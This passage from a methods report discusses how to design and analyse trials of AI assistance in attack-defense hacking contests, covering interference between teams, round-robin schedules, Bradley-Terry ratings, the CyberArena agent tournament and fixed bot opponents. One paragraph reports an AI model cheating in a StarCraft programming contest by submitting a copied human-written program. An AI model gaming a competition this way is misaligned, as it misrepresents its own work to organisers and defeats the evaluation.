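The covariance is positive when attacks and patches tend to succeed together, and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. A test that assumes independence sets the covariance to zero, so it overstates the uncertainty if the true covariance is positive and understates it if negative. With success rates of 28.3 and 54.3 percent, a correlation of +0.3 would reduce the standard error by about 16 percent, and a correlation of −0.3 would increase it by about 14 percent.

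An early patch closes the hole that the attacker needs, which lowers the correlation between one team's attack and its opponent's patch. Obvious flaws raise it because both sides find them easily, and so may defenders who patch a hole only after someone has come through it. In the published results, the opponent patched something in 8 of the 13 cases where an attack succeeded and in 17 of the 33 where it failed. That is a correlation of about +0.09, so these effects roughly cancel out.

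The larger problem is that the formula covers one attack and one patch, while each match contains two of each. The two teams both succeeded or both failed at patching in 16 of the 23 matches, and at attacking in 18. Because the two records from a match usually agree, the 46 records contain less information than 46 independent ones would. The independent test is therefore too optimistic, even though the correlation between attack and patching is slightly positive.

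A test that treats each match as one observation avoids the problem. It subtracts the number of successful attacks from the number of successful patches in each match, then checks how often randomly reversing the signs of these differences gives a total as extreme as the real one. On the published results, this test gives a p-value of about 0.049, compared with 0.0193 in the original test. Four machine names appear twice in the results, and combining the matches on each of those machines raises the p-value to about 0.13. Ignoring the pairing therefore overstated the evidence that these agents patched more often than they broke in, which is fairly weak.

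This problem takes another form when teams in a trial play many different opponents, because matches that share a team are also related.

### One AI model against another

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, pitted different models against each other. The setup was similar, with an attacking and a defending agent per team, but matches lasted 20 minutes and used ten machines. Alias1, a model made by the researchers' company, Alias Robotics, won 2 matches, drew 4 and lost 4 against GPT-5. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won 3, drew 5 and lost 2.

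These are all mixed matches, where "treatment" means using alias1 instead of the rival model. With a draw counted as half a win, alias1 scored 40 percent against GPT-5, a gap of −20 percentage points. The direct effect on win rate is half the gap, so switching from GPT-5 to alias1 against a GPT-5 opponent would lower a team's win rate by 10 points. With only ten matches, four of them draws, the true effect could easily be zero or positive. To learn whether the models differ more in attack or in defense, researchers would also need matches between two copies of alias1 and between two copies of GPT-5, with flags as the outcome.

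In a second comparison on two easy machines, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested complete products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each product combines a model with software that plans its work and runs its tools. Both parts changed at once, so we can't tell from the results which one mattered. The headline figure is that alias1, in the company's own software, scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best product. But this figure uses alias1's best scores from four matchups, while each rival had only one, and the best of four scores will usually beat a single score even if the products are equally good.

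### Agents guided by game theory

In January 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a way of guiding AI agents in attack-defense matches. Their software reads an agent's activity log and draws a graph of the possible routes to a break-in. It then calculates where an attacker and a defender should each concentrate, and adds a new summary to the agent's instructions about every five interactions. The researchers gave this guidance to a team's attacker, its defender or both, and played each version against an unguided team using the same model.

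They used two machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, which they rate "very easy". The last column below averages the results from both machines and counts a draw as half a win.

| Who gets guidance | Cowsay, win–loss | Pingpong, win–loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3%–42.9% | 19%–23.8% | 46% |
| Defender only | 57.1%–28.6% | 25%–15% | 60% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9%–23.5% | 13.6%–31.8% | 53% |
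| Both, sharing one graph | 38.1%–33.3% | 52.4%–28.6% | 57% |

The 2:1 advantage they report is the Cowsay result for guiding only the defender. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a 2:1 advantage to the version with a shared graph. In the January results, that version won by about 1.8 to 1 on Pingpong and only 1.1 to 1 on Cowsay. It did much better against the team with separate graphs, winning 55 percent of matches and losing 15 percent on Cowsay, but both sides had guidance in those matches.

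Even the original 2:1 result may be due to chance. The researchers report 25 matches per pairing, but 57.1 percent isn't a possible share of 25 matches. Twelve wins, six losses and three draws in 21 matches would produce the published figures. If that count is correct, two equal teams would have a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 6 about 24 percent of the time.

These matches estimate the gap between guided and unguided agents. Both sides always had AI, so the 2:1 figure doesn't measure the advantage of having AI over having none.

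The researchers also tested guided attackers on a passive target. The agents succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts without guidance and in 6 of 14 with the best form of guidance. In the live matches, attackers with that form of guidance lost more often than they won. The researchers suspect that guided attackers kept trying routes that no longer worked. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, a tool can help against a target that stays the same but be useless against one that responds.

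### Randomizing players and correcting the results afterwards

Sometimes researchers can't control who plays whom. *Treatment Effect Estimation Amidst Dynamic Network Interference in Online Gaming Experiments* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The researchers tested a new feature in a mobile game played by teams of five. They randomly assigned individual players to the treatment or control group, and the game then matched players into teams by its usual process. If any player on a team was in the treatment group, the whole team got the feature, so many players in the control group used it in some of their games.

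The experiment covered 58,565 players over two weeks and measured their engagement on a scale the researchers don't explain. Control players who never used the feature made up only about 7.8 percent of the sample. They were also less active to begin with, because frequent players are more likely to meet a treated teammate.

| Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Treatment group and whole control group | 0.960 |
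| Treatment group and control players who never used the feature | 5.270 |
| Corrected estimate | 2.113 |

The first comparison gives an estimate that is too low because many control players got the feature, and the second gives one that is too high because the remaining control players were less active. To correct the estimate, Zhu and colleagues used data from before the experiment to predict how many games with the feature each player would play. They gave more weight to players whose actual number was unlikely given that prediction, to make players with different levels of exposure comparable. They also predicted how engaged each player would have been without the feature.

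The correction works only if the earlier data capture everything that affects both exposure and engagement. That is doubtful here, because a player who becomes keener during the two weeks plays more games, which increases both. The true effect may be near 2.1, but the estimates in the table differ by up to a factor of five depending on the analysis. In a hacking trial that assigns AI match by match, researchers set the exposure themselves and don't have to predict it.

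Zhu and colleagues also ignored the opposing team and treated each game as five players against the environment. Their method deals with influence between teammates, as when three of Cedar's players have AI and share what they find with the other three, but it doesn't estimate δ. Ignoring the opponent may be reasonable for a feature meant to keep people playing, but in an attack-defense match the opponent's AI can change the result as much as the team's own.

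## What can a round-robin schedule separate, and what can it not?

When researchers draw opponents at random, some teams get harder ones than others. A round robin removes most of that difference because every team plays every other team once. With n teams there are n(n − 1)/2 matches. For 12 teams that is 66 matches, which organizers can run in 11 rounds of six. Any two of these teams share ten opponents, and their eleventh opponents are each other. A small difference remains because no team can face itself. If Ash defends 2 flags per match better than Birch, Birch's opponents are on average 2/11, or about 0.18, flags per match harder to attack than Ash's.

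Suppose a lottery gives six of the 12 teams AI for the whole event. The schedule then has 36 matches between an assisted and an unassisted team, 15 between two assisted teams, and 15 between two unassisted teams. In the flag example, assisted teams average 3.18 more flags than unassisted ones, the same gap as in a shared competition of 12 teams. But researchers can now sort the results by whether the opponent had AI, which gives them 30 results each for Y(0,0) and Y(1,1) and 36 each for Y(1,0) and Y(0,1). They can therefore estimate τ, δ and the interaction from one event.

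### Turning wins into ratings

A tool can't raise every team's win rate by the same number of points, because the strongest teams have little left to gain. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, avoids this by giving each team a strength, s. In the form that *CO-Bench* (2025) uses to compare AI agents on optimization problems, team i beats team j with probability:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A team of strength 4 therefore beats a team of strength 1 in four matches out of five. To find the strengths, a program starts with equal values and adjusts them until each team's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A draw counts as half a win for each side.

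It is easier to add AI to the model after taking logarithms. Let θ be the natural logarithm of a team's strength, and let z be 1 if the team has AI in that match and 0 if it doesn't. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The model with AI is:

logit P(i beats j) = θᵢ − θⱼ + β(zᵢ − zⱼ)

In the earlier example, an assisted team beat an equally skilled unassisted team 70 percent of the time. The odds are 7 to 3, so β = ln(7/3) = 0.85. If a strong team beats a weak one 80 percent of the time without AI, the logit of its win probability is 1.39.

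| Who has AI | Logit | Strong team wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.39 | 80% |
| Strong team only | 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23 | 90% |
| Weak team only | 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 | 63% |
| Both | 1.39 | 80% |

The second and third rows use unrounded values. The same β adds 10 percentage points to the strong team's win rate and 17 to the weak team's. A team that already won 95 percent of its matches would rise to only 98 percent.

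β can be read as a difference in Elo ratings, which are used in chess. The Elo formula has a scaling number that sets the units (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024, *Tournament design*). With the usual value of 400, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a β of 0.85 equals about 147 points.

The model has only one coefficient for AI, β, although the report's other measures use two, one for the direct effect and one for the opponent effect. Ash's odds of beating Birch are the inverse of Birch's odds of beating Ash, so whatever Ash's AI adds to Ash's logit, it subtracts from Birch's. Replacing β(zᵢ − zⱼ) with τzᵢ − δzⱼ would therefore require τ = δ. Because the model forces the two effects to be equal on the logit scale, an estimate of β is no evidence that AI helps attack as much as defense.

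Researchers can also test whether AI adds the same β to every team. If it does, the odds between two teams should be the same when both have AI as when neither does. Suppose the strong team wins 80 percent of matches without AI and 65 percent when both sides have it. Its logit falls from 1.39 to 0.62, so AI helped the weak team by 0.77 logits more than the strong one. A single β would hide this difference, and to detect it researchers need the same pairs of teams to meet under both conditions.

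### When a team never changes condition

Suppose Ash always has AI, and Birch and Cedar never do. Over many matches, Ash has beaten each of them 70 percent of the time, while Birch and Cedar have split their matches with each other evenly. Here are three explanations for these results, with Birch and Cedar's skill set to 0.

| Explanation | Ash's skill, θ | Effect of AI, β | Ash's predicted win rate |
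|---|---|---|---|
| The teams are equally skilled and AI helps | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Ash is more skilled and AI does nothing | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| Ash is less skilled and AI helps a lot | −1.15 | 2 | 70% |

All three fit perfectly. In general, adding any number to β and subtracting it from the skill of every assisted team leaves every prediction unchanged, so more matches wouldn't help separate β from those teams' skill.

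Software may still print an estimate of β. Many programs pull the ratings toward zero to keep them stable, which favors one split between skill and AI over the others. This amounts to assuming that assisted and unassisted teams are equally skilled on average. That assumption is reasonable if a lottery decided which teams got AI, and β is then roughly the difference between the two groups' average ratings. If teams chose for themselves, as at Hack The Box's events, the assumption is probably false, and β also includes any existing difference in skill between the teams that chose AI and those that didn't.

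Even if a lottery assigns the teams, one group of six may be stronger than the other by luck, and more matches between the same teams don't correct that. A crossover schedule avoids this problem by switching which side has the AI. For example, in a double round robin, which takes 132 matches for 12 teams, every pair meets twice and the AI can switch sides between the two meetings. With the strong and weak teams above, the strong team wins 90 percent of matches when it has AI and 63 percent when its opponent does. Half the difference between the logits of those win rates is (2.23 − 0.54)/2 = 0.85, which estimates the effect of AI. This calculation removes the skill difference but not carryover between the two meetings.

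### Separate ratings for attack and defense

Counting flags instead of wins lets researchers give each team two ratings. The number of flags that i captures from j is:

flags = μ + aᵢ − dⱼ + τzᵢ − δzⱼ + pᵢⱼ + luck

Here a is a team's attack strength, d is its defense strength, and p covers anything specific to how i's attack fares against j's defense. Psychologists use the same structure, called the social relations model, to study how members of a group rate one another. One person may rate everybody highly, another may get high ratings from everybody, and two people may like each other in particular.

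In this invented example, μ is 4 and no team has AI. Ash attacks well and defends badly (a = 2, d = −2), Birch is average at both, and Cedar attacks badly and defends well (a = −2, d = 2).

| Match | Score |
|---|---|
| Ash – Birch | 6 – 6 |
| Ash – Cedar | 4 – 4 |
| Birch – Cedar | 2 – 2 |

Every match is a draw, so Bradley–Terry gives all three teams the same rating even though their abilities differ greatly. If an AI tool turned Cedar into a team like Ash, β would be zero.

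If each team stays in one condition throughout, researchers can't separate τ from attack skill or δ from defense skill. If a lottery assigns teams to those conditions, the difference between the groups' average attack ratings estimates τ, and the difference between their average defense ratings estimates δ.

The interaction is easier to estimate, because differences in skill between the groups cancel out. In the earlier example where effects multiply, the four averages are 4, 7, 2 and 3.5. Suppose the assisted teams are also more skilled, so that even without assistance they would capture 1 more flag and lose half a flag fewer than the others.

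| | True average | What researchers observe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI | 4 | 4 |
| Only the team has AI | 7 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| Only the opponent has AI | 2 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Both have AI | 3.5 | 3.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 4 |

The direct effect against unassisted opponents now looks like 4 flags instead of 3, but the interaction, 4 − 8 − 1.5 + 4 = −1.5, is still correct. So a round robin can show whether AI helps less against assisted opponents even if it can't show how much AI helps. This assumes that the effects of attack and defense skill add together. If strong attackers gain most against weak defenders, differences in skill alone can look like an interaction between the two sides' AI.

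In a single round robin, researchers can't separate the pair-specific terms from luck, because each pair meets only once. If Ash takes 9 flags from Birch when the ratings predict 6, Ash may have a technique that works especially well against Birch, or it may just have been lucky. To tell which, researchers would need the two teams to meet again, preferably on a different service.

The attack-defense model can also be fitted to data from a shared competition if the organizers record who stole flags from whom, since that log has the same form as a round robin's results. But in a shared competition, Ash's AI can change how many flags Birch steals from Cedar, for example when Birch copies Ash's exploit, and the model has no term for this effect.

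### How much information is in 66 matches?

If Ash's best player is ill during the event, Ash will probably do worse than expected against every other team. The results of matches that share a team are therefore related, so the 66 matches contain less information than 66 unrelated ones would.

*Dyadic Regression* (2019) shows that, with N participants, the variance of a total over all pairs contains N(N − 1)(N − 2) covariance terms for pairs that share one member. For 12 teams, that is 1,320 terms, compared with 66 for the matches' own variances. If the correlation between matches that share a team is 0.1, the variance of the average number of flags captured per match is 1 + 1,320 × 0.1/66 = 3 times as large as it would be for independent matches, so the 66 matches provide about as much information as 22 independent ones.

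How much a team's bad luck distorts the estimate of AI's effect depends on the schedule. If Ash has AI in all 11 of its matches, its bad luck makes AI look worse in every one. Much of the distortion cancels out if Ash has AI in only about half of them.

Standard errors differ in which matches they treat as related. Ordinary robust standard errors treat every match as independent, so they leave out what *Dyadic Regression* identifies as the dominant part of the variance. In research on pairs of countries, the most common remedy is to cluster by pair, according to *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021). In a hacking trial, clustering by pair would allow for a link between two matches of Ash against Birch, but not between Ash's match against Birch and its match against Cedar. Dyadic-robust standard errors assume that two matches are independent only if they have no team in common.

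To calculate them, a program takes the error in each match, which is the difference between the actual and predicted results. It multiplies the errors of every two matches that share a team, weights these products according to how each match affects the estimate, and adds them to the variance. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) extends the method to repeated meetings and to logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model with a treatment term.

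The theory behind these standard errors assumes many participants, and 12 teams are few. Researchers can instead use team random effects, which means assuming that the teams' attack and defense strengths come from bell curves, estimating how wide those curves are, and including that spread in the margin of error. This can work better in a small trial if the assumed shape is about right. However, a single random effect for overall skill would miss that teams like Ash and Cedar are good at only one side. To test whether AI had any effect at all, researchers can also repeat the lottery over teams, as in a shared competition, and recalculate β for each of the 924 possible draws. That test doesn't require any assumption about which matches are related.

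### CyberArena

In October 2026, researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz, UC Santa Barbara and other institutions published CyberArena, a tournament of AI agents with separate ratings for attack and defense. It had 12 entrants, each a model paired with the software that runs it, and 466 valid matches. These details come from *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

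A match had three 20-minute rounds. Both agents attacked and defended at the same time, and each ran a copy of the same service. At the start of each round, the organizers planted new targets and cancelled the flags stolen in the previous round, but patches stayed in place. An agent could change its code or restart its service. If it switched the service off or blocked all traffic, automatic checks caught this and it lost points. Of the 40 services, 14 were based on past attack-defense contests such as FAUST CTF and the DEF CON final, and 26 came from publicly known flaws in open-source software.

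The score had three equal parts: the rounds in which the agent captured the opponent's flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and availability. Whenever one agent captures a flag, its opponent loses that round on defense. If every service stays up, the average score is therefore about 67 out of 100, however good the agents are. 机器之心 likewise describes the scores as relative, like Elo ratings. The scores can't be used to tell whether this year's agents capture more flags than last year's.

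The researchers judged that playing every combination would take too much computing time. By my arithmetic, one meeting of each pair on each of the 40 services would take 2,640 matches. They began with 48 randomly chosen matches to get rough ratings, then added matches in batches of 24. After each batch, a program re-estimated every agent's abilities and chose the next matches by how much information each was expected to add. Its model rated each agent separately on attack, defense and availability. It also accounted for the difficulty of each service, the type of flaw, the round, and whether the agent had won or lost the previous round.

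| Entrant | Score | Win rate | Model cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 78.6 | 83% | $17.70 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 73.8 | 86% | $30.60 |
| GLM-5.3, in OpenCode | 68.5 | at most 59% | $4.70 |
| The other nine | 56.3 to 67.1 | at most 59% | – |

The researchers also fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.85. (This τ is unrelated to the direct effect.) With 12 entrants and no ties, a τ of 0.85 means that the two rankings order about 5 of the 66 pairs differently.

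Bradley–Terry ranked Claude Opus 5 first. In its eight direct meetings with the second-ranked agent, it had three wins, two losses and three draws. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), so the tournament didn't settle which was better. Ranking by wins can also give a different order from ranking by points, since an agent can win often by small margins. Claude Opus 5 joined only in the 18th of 22 batches, and the scheduling program chose its opponents, so its raw win rate isn't directly comparable with the other agents'.

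Attack and defense ability correlated at 0.85 across the 12 entrants, which helps explain why a single rating gave almost the same order. GPT-5.6 Sol stood out most for its speed of defense. In the first round, its median time to a first patch was 2.3 minutes, while the other agents' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, it stole a flag from Claude Opus 4.8 after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service after 1.2 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the same flaw and two variants of it, but waited until minute 18.9 to install all three fixes together.

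CyberArena also compared defended with undefended targets. Working alone against undefended targets, with two attempts each, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 of the 40 challenges. In the third round of live matches on those 30, they captured the flag only 52, 37 and 35 percent of the time, respectively.

Defenders may not explain all of that fall. The researchers picked the 30 challenges because all three agents had solved them, and some of those successes were probably lucky. During the matches, the agents also had to protect their own services, faced new targets, and had only 20 minutes per round. Still, a fall of 48 to 65 percentage points is large, and it supports the RAND researchers' worry about testing AI only on passive targets. The fall isn't an estimate of δ, because no agent faced a live opponent without AI.

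Skill and treatment mostly don't need to be separated for AI agents, because the model and its software are the whole team. Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same software, so that difference comes from the model. The tournament can't show how much either model would help six human players, but it compares many models, unlike the 23 Cyber Mayhem matches that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran.

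A rating assumes that a competitor's strength stays the same throughout a tournament. In a hacking tournament, an agent that downloaded someone else's exploits halfway through would break that assumption. Something similar happened in StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models write programs to play the video game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra was doing badly until it downloaded a leading human-written program and entered that instead, according to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra 在《星际争霸》AI 对战中作弊被抓包*. The organizer removed the copied code.

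### Playing fewer matches

Organizers can shorten a round robin in several ways. A partial round robin schedules only some of the possible pairs, chosen in advance. European soccer's club competitions have used this format for their first phase since 2024, with each of 36 clubs playing only six or eight others, depending on the competition (Devriesere et al.). A Swiss-system tournament, common in chess, instead pairs players with similar records in each round. CyberArena also uses earlier results to choose matches, but its program does so by estimating how much each possible match would reveal.

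In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a match provides about the difference between two ratings is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one side wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 when p is 95 percent, so the uneven match provides about a fifth as much information.

*The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2022) simulated tournaments of 32 players, with a million runs for each of six sets of win probabilities. It measured accuracy by counting inversions, cases in which a weaker player finished above a stronger one.

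| Format | Matches |
|---|---|
| Knockout, with extra matches to rank the losers | 80 |
| Swiss system, 5 rounds | 80 |
| Knockout with three matches per pairing | 240 |
| Round robin | 496 |
| Double round robin | 992 |

A second round robin reduced inversions by about 15 percent with chess ratings and by 40 percent when skill differences were largest. Playing three matches per knockout pairing instead of one reduced them by less than 8 percent. For a given number of matches, the Swiss system generally ranked the whole field most accurately. With five rounds, it produced fewer inversions than the knockout in 56 percent of comparisons using chess ratings and in 94 percent when skill differences were largest.

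Recent AI tournaments use similar shortcuts. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a contest between coding agents, began with a full round robin of 45 matches, which implies ten entrants. It then placed a latecomer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five chosen matches instead of ten. In *DR-Arena* (2026), which ranks AI research agents, the number of matches grows as n log₂ n instead of n². For 100 agents, that is about 660 matches, compared with 4,950 in a round robin. For the six agents it tested, both methods need about 15.

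However, these formats are designed to rank competitors, while a trial of AI assistance has to compare conditions. In a large Swiss tournament of equally skilled teams, half of them with AI, suppose every first-round match is mixed and assisted teams win 70 percent of them. In the second round, winners would play winners and losers would play losers, so only 42 percent of matches would be mixed (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). As assisted teams rose, they would meet one another more often, and their win rates would fall toward 50 percent even though the tool worked as well as before.

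Devriesere and colleagues warn that adding up points treats a win over a strong opponent the same as a win over a weak one, which matters most when schedules differ. Ratings account for opponents' strength, but only if the model is right. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that Bradley–Terry predicted less well when some language models played far more than others, and that it also worked less well for those that won much more often than they lost. In the extreme case, a team that wins every match has no finite rating, because a higher rating always fits its record better. Calculating one then requires a starting assumption about how strong teams can be.

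For a hacking trial, a balanced partial schedule may be better than a Swiss one. Suppose each of 12 teams, six of them assisted, plays three assisted and three unassisted opponents. That takes 36 matches, of which 18 are mixed, 9 have AI on both sides and 9 have none. All teams face the same share of assisted opponents, so with additive effects the gap in average flags between assisted and unassisted teams equals τ, or 3, compared with 3.18 in the full round robin of 66 matches. The shorter schedule gives a less precise estimate of each team's skill, and a team's results depend more on which opponents it gets, so researchers should also draw the pairings at random within these limits.

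Organizers who want an adaptive schedule can use a program to choose which teams meet, but they should still assign AI at random in each match. Otherwise the program might keep giving AI to teams in a particular situation, such as those whose ratings are least certain.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

All these ratings place teams on a single scale. If Ash usually beats Birch and Birch usually beats Cedar, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that Ash will usually beat Cedar. This property is called transitivity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of a popular chatbot ranking, lists it among Bradley–Terry's key assumptions, along with unbiased selection of which competitors meet.

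In hacking contests, head-to-head results could easily form a cycle. Suppose Ash is good at exploiting web flaws, Birch memory flaws and Cedar login flaws. Birch is bad at patching web flaws, Cedar at patching memory flaws and Ash at patching login flaws. Then Ash beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar and Cedar beats Ash. This is somewhat plausible because CyberArena found that, except in cryptography, an agent that was especially good at attacking one type of flaw wasn't necessarily good at defending against it.

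If each team in this cycle beats the next 70 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry rates all three the same and predicts 50 percent for every match. If Ash and Cedar had never met, it would predict from the other two results that Ash beats Cedar 84 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30. A full round robin limits the harm because a team's average result against the whole field is meaningful without a model. A partial or adaptive schedule relies on the model to estimate the results of matches that nobody played. Sziklai and colleagues assumed transitivity in their simulations, so the Swiss system's advantage might be smaller in a contest with many cycles.

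Separate attack and defense ratings don't solve the problem. Without the pair-specific terms, the formula above gives Ash's expected margin over Birch as Ash's a + d minus Birch's a + d, which again places all teams on a single scale. Researchers need either the pair-specific terms or separate ratings for each type of flaw, as in CyberArena, and both require more matches.

A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can appear by luck even when the teams are equally good. If three equal teams each play one another once, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. Among 12 equal teams there are 220 groups of three, so about 55 would form cycles by luck. To tell a real cycle from luck, researchers have to make the same teams play one another repeatedly.

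A similar pattern could affect the estimate for AI. If a tool is much better at finding web flaws than memory flaws, it will help more against Birch than against Cedar, and β will be an average over the opponents in the schedule. Two trials of the same tool could then produce different estimates because one had more teams like Birch.

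## What do fixed scripted or bot opponents solve, and what do they give up?

In every design so far, a team's result depends on which other teams it meets and whether those teams have AI. Researchers can remove this dependence by having every team play the same fixed opponent, whose behavior they set in advance, such as a program that attacks on a timetable. Each team gets its own copy on its own network, so giving Ash the AI tool doesn't change Cedar's game.

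Each team then has just two possible scores, one with AI and one without, as in a drug trial. If b stands for the opponent, the simple comparison of assisted with unassisted teams estimates:

Y(1,b) − Y(0,b)

This is the direct effect of AI against opponent b. Suppose b plays like an unassisted team in the earlier flag example. Unassisted teams then capture 4 flags from it and assisted teams capture 7, so the gap is τ = 3, instead of the 5 found in mixed matches.

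Win rates against a bot can also show whether AI helps teams overall. When teams play one another, their average win rate is always 50 percent, even if they all improve. If their average against a bot rose from 40 to 60 percent when every team had AI, that would show an overall gain. Researchers can also reuse the same bot to test next year's AI tool.

Teams that play separate copies of a bot can still affect one another's results. If the copies share a memory, what the bot learns from Ash can change how it plays against Cedar, and if they share a server, Ash's traffic can slow Cedar's game. Players can also tell other teams what they learn about the bot. Researchers should analyze each team's own flags instead of its rank, because a rank depends on how the other teams did.

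Researchers who use one fixed opponent learn nothing about the opponent effect, δ, or the effect of giving everyone AI. They could add a second version of the bot, with AI, but the difference between the two versions would show only what AI adds to that bot. Human opponents might gain more or less from it.

### From an idle machine to a language-model agent

| Fixed opponent | What it tests | Does it respond to the team? |
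|---|---|---|
| Unpatched reference machine | Attack | No |
| Scripted attack stream | Defense | Only in ways the script allows for |
| Trained bot with a frozen policy | Attack or defense, depending on the bot | Yes, as it learned to in training |
| Frozen language-model agent | Both | Yes, and it can write new exploits and patches |

Many attack-defense competitions already include the simplest kind of fixed opponent, which players call the NOP team (after "no operation", a processor instruction that does nothing). It is the organizers' own copy of the vulnerable machine, and players use it to test their exploits. Nobody patches it or attacks from it, so it is a passive target, like those in RAND's trial. A trial could use it to measure how soon a team had a working attack, but not whether that attack would survive a patch.

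A scripted attack stream tests defense. A program sends the same exploits to every team on the same timetable, perhaps an easy one after 60 minutes and a harder one after 90, and researchers record when each team patches each vulnerability. Organizers would have to write this program specially. At ENOWARS, for example, the organizers' program never runs exploits.

Scripts can have very different styles. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) describes two scripted attackers for MiniCAGE, a simulated network of 13 computers. B-Line goes straight for the critical server, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way there.

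Trained bots learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many simulated games and adjusts itself to favor actions that earned points. Researchers then freeze its policy, the rule that turns what the bot observes into an action. A frozen bot still responds to events during a game, but it doesn't learn from one game to the next.

Many of these bots play in CAGE Challenge 4 (CAGE 4), a simulated company network in which defenders choose from a short list of actions, such as restoring a computer from a clean copy. These bots don't read code or write patches, so they couldn't join a real attack-defense competition without a lot of extra software. Rice, Park and Kwasinski write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that they know of no defender trained this way that protects a real network.

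A language-model agent is the closest of the four to a human team, because it can look for new flaws and fix them. CyberArena's agents did both on real services. To make one a fixed opponent, researchers would save its model version, instructions, tools and settings, and clear its memory before every match. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, so researchers who hope to repeat a trial are safer using a model they can download and store.

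### Keeping the opponent the same

Two copies of the same bot may make different moves because most bots make some choices at random, in a sequence determined by a number called a seed. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) plots 50 games between one scripted attacker and one frozen defender, in which the attacks took many different courses.

If researchers use one seed for all teams, they remove some luck, but their result may depend on that seed. It is safer to use several seeds, each equally often with assisted and unassisted teams. Games with the same seed can still differ, because the bot's choices also depend on what the team does.

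CAGE 4's official evaluation script sets the random seed for the simulated network but not for the defender's choices. A defender loses points when attackers disrupt the network's users and services, so the best possible score is zero. When Rice and colleagues ran the same two-game test twice, they got average scores of −196.5 and −181. After they fixed both seeds, two computers gave the same result to the last printed digit.

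They then measured how much this randomness matters for KEEP, one of two CAGE 4 defenders whose creators released working versions. Against the standard scripted attacker, KEEP's scores from the same starting conditions had a standard deviation of 59.4 points, while differences between starting conditions had one of 21.0. The share of the variance that came from KEEP's own random choices, and from how the game developed after them, was therefore:

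59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) = 88.9%

A few unusually variable starting conditions account for part of this. Without the five most variable, the share is 72 percent. Even so, averages over 100 games differed by as much as 14.9 points between runs of the same defender. A human team might play a fixed opponent only once, and if that opponent were as erratic as KEEP, the bot's luck would strongly affect the team's score.

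Researchers also need to pin versions, which means recording and keeping the exact version of every piece of software. KEEP and the other released defender, H-MARL Expert, need incompatible versions of some shared software, so Rice and colleagues packaged each one separately. They also had to find the right version of one component themselves, because neither defender's published files specified it and the software wouldn't load without it.

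A bot that crashes makes its opponent look stronger than it is, so organizers should check that the bot works before and during each match. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes such checks on a platform for testing attacks on language models. Before a participant can play, the platform checks that the participant's software is running and sends a trial request for each claimed ability. The teams' own services still need the usual uptime checks.

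Hidden scoring rules can also distort a comparison. CAGE 4 ignores a command sent to a defending agent that is still busy with an earlier one. If the ignored command was to restore a computer, the defender loses a point anyway, a penalty that the published scoring tables don't mention. KEEP's software avoids this by waiting until the agent is free. When Rice and colleagues switched the waiting off, KEEP lost another 99.6 points per game, almost entirely because of the penalty. The rule applies to everyone, but an AI tool that sent commands quickly could lose far more points to it than a person would.

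### Why a human red team is not a fixed opponent

In some defense contests, the organizers employ a red team, a single group of people who attack all the competitors. The red team doesn't attack everyone in the same way.

Anthropic entered its AI model Claude in two rounds of one such contest in 2025, the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Claude placed 10th of 28 teams in the eight-hour qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional final. In the qualifier, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams, so 10th place may overstate how well Claude defended. However, Claude had an outdated version of one of its tools, which would have lowered its result. In the final, the human teams had to defend physical devices such as security cameras, but Claude did not.

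A red team also reintroduces interference between teams, because its time is limited. Suppose the attackers have 24 hours to divide among 12 teams, six of them assisted. An unassisted team loses 10 points per hour of attack, and an assisted team loses 8. If every team is attacked for two hours, unassisted teams lose 20 points and assisted teams lose 16, a difference of 4. But if the attackers give up on each assisted team after an hour and spend three hours on each unassisted team instead, unassisted teams lose 30 points and assisted teams lose 8, so the difference grows to 22. The bias could also go the other way if the attackers were curious about the AI and spent extra time on the assisted teams.

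Organizers can give the red team a written plan, have it spend equal hours on each team, and not tell it which teams have AI. They can also randomize who attacks whom and in what order, because attackers improve during the day. A stricter plan makes the red team more like a script and less able to react as a real attacker would.

### How much the answer depends on the opponent

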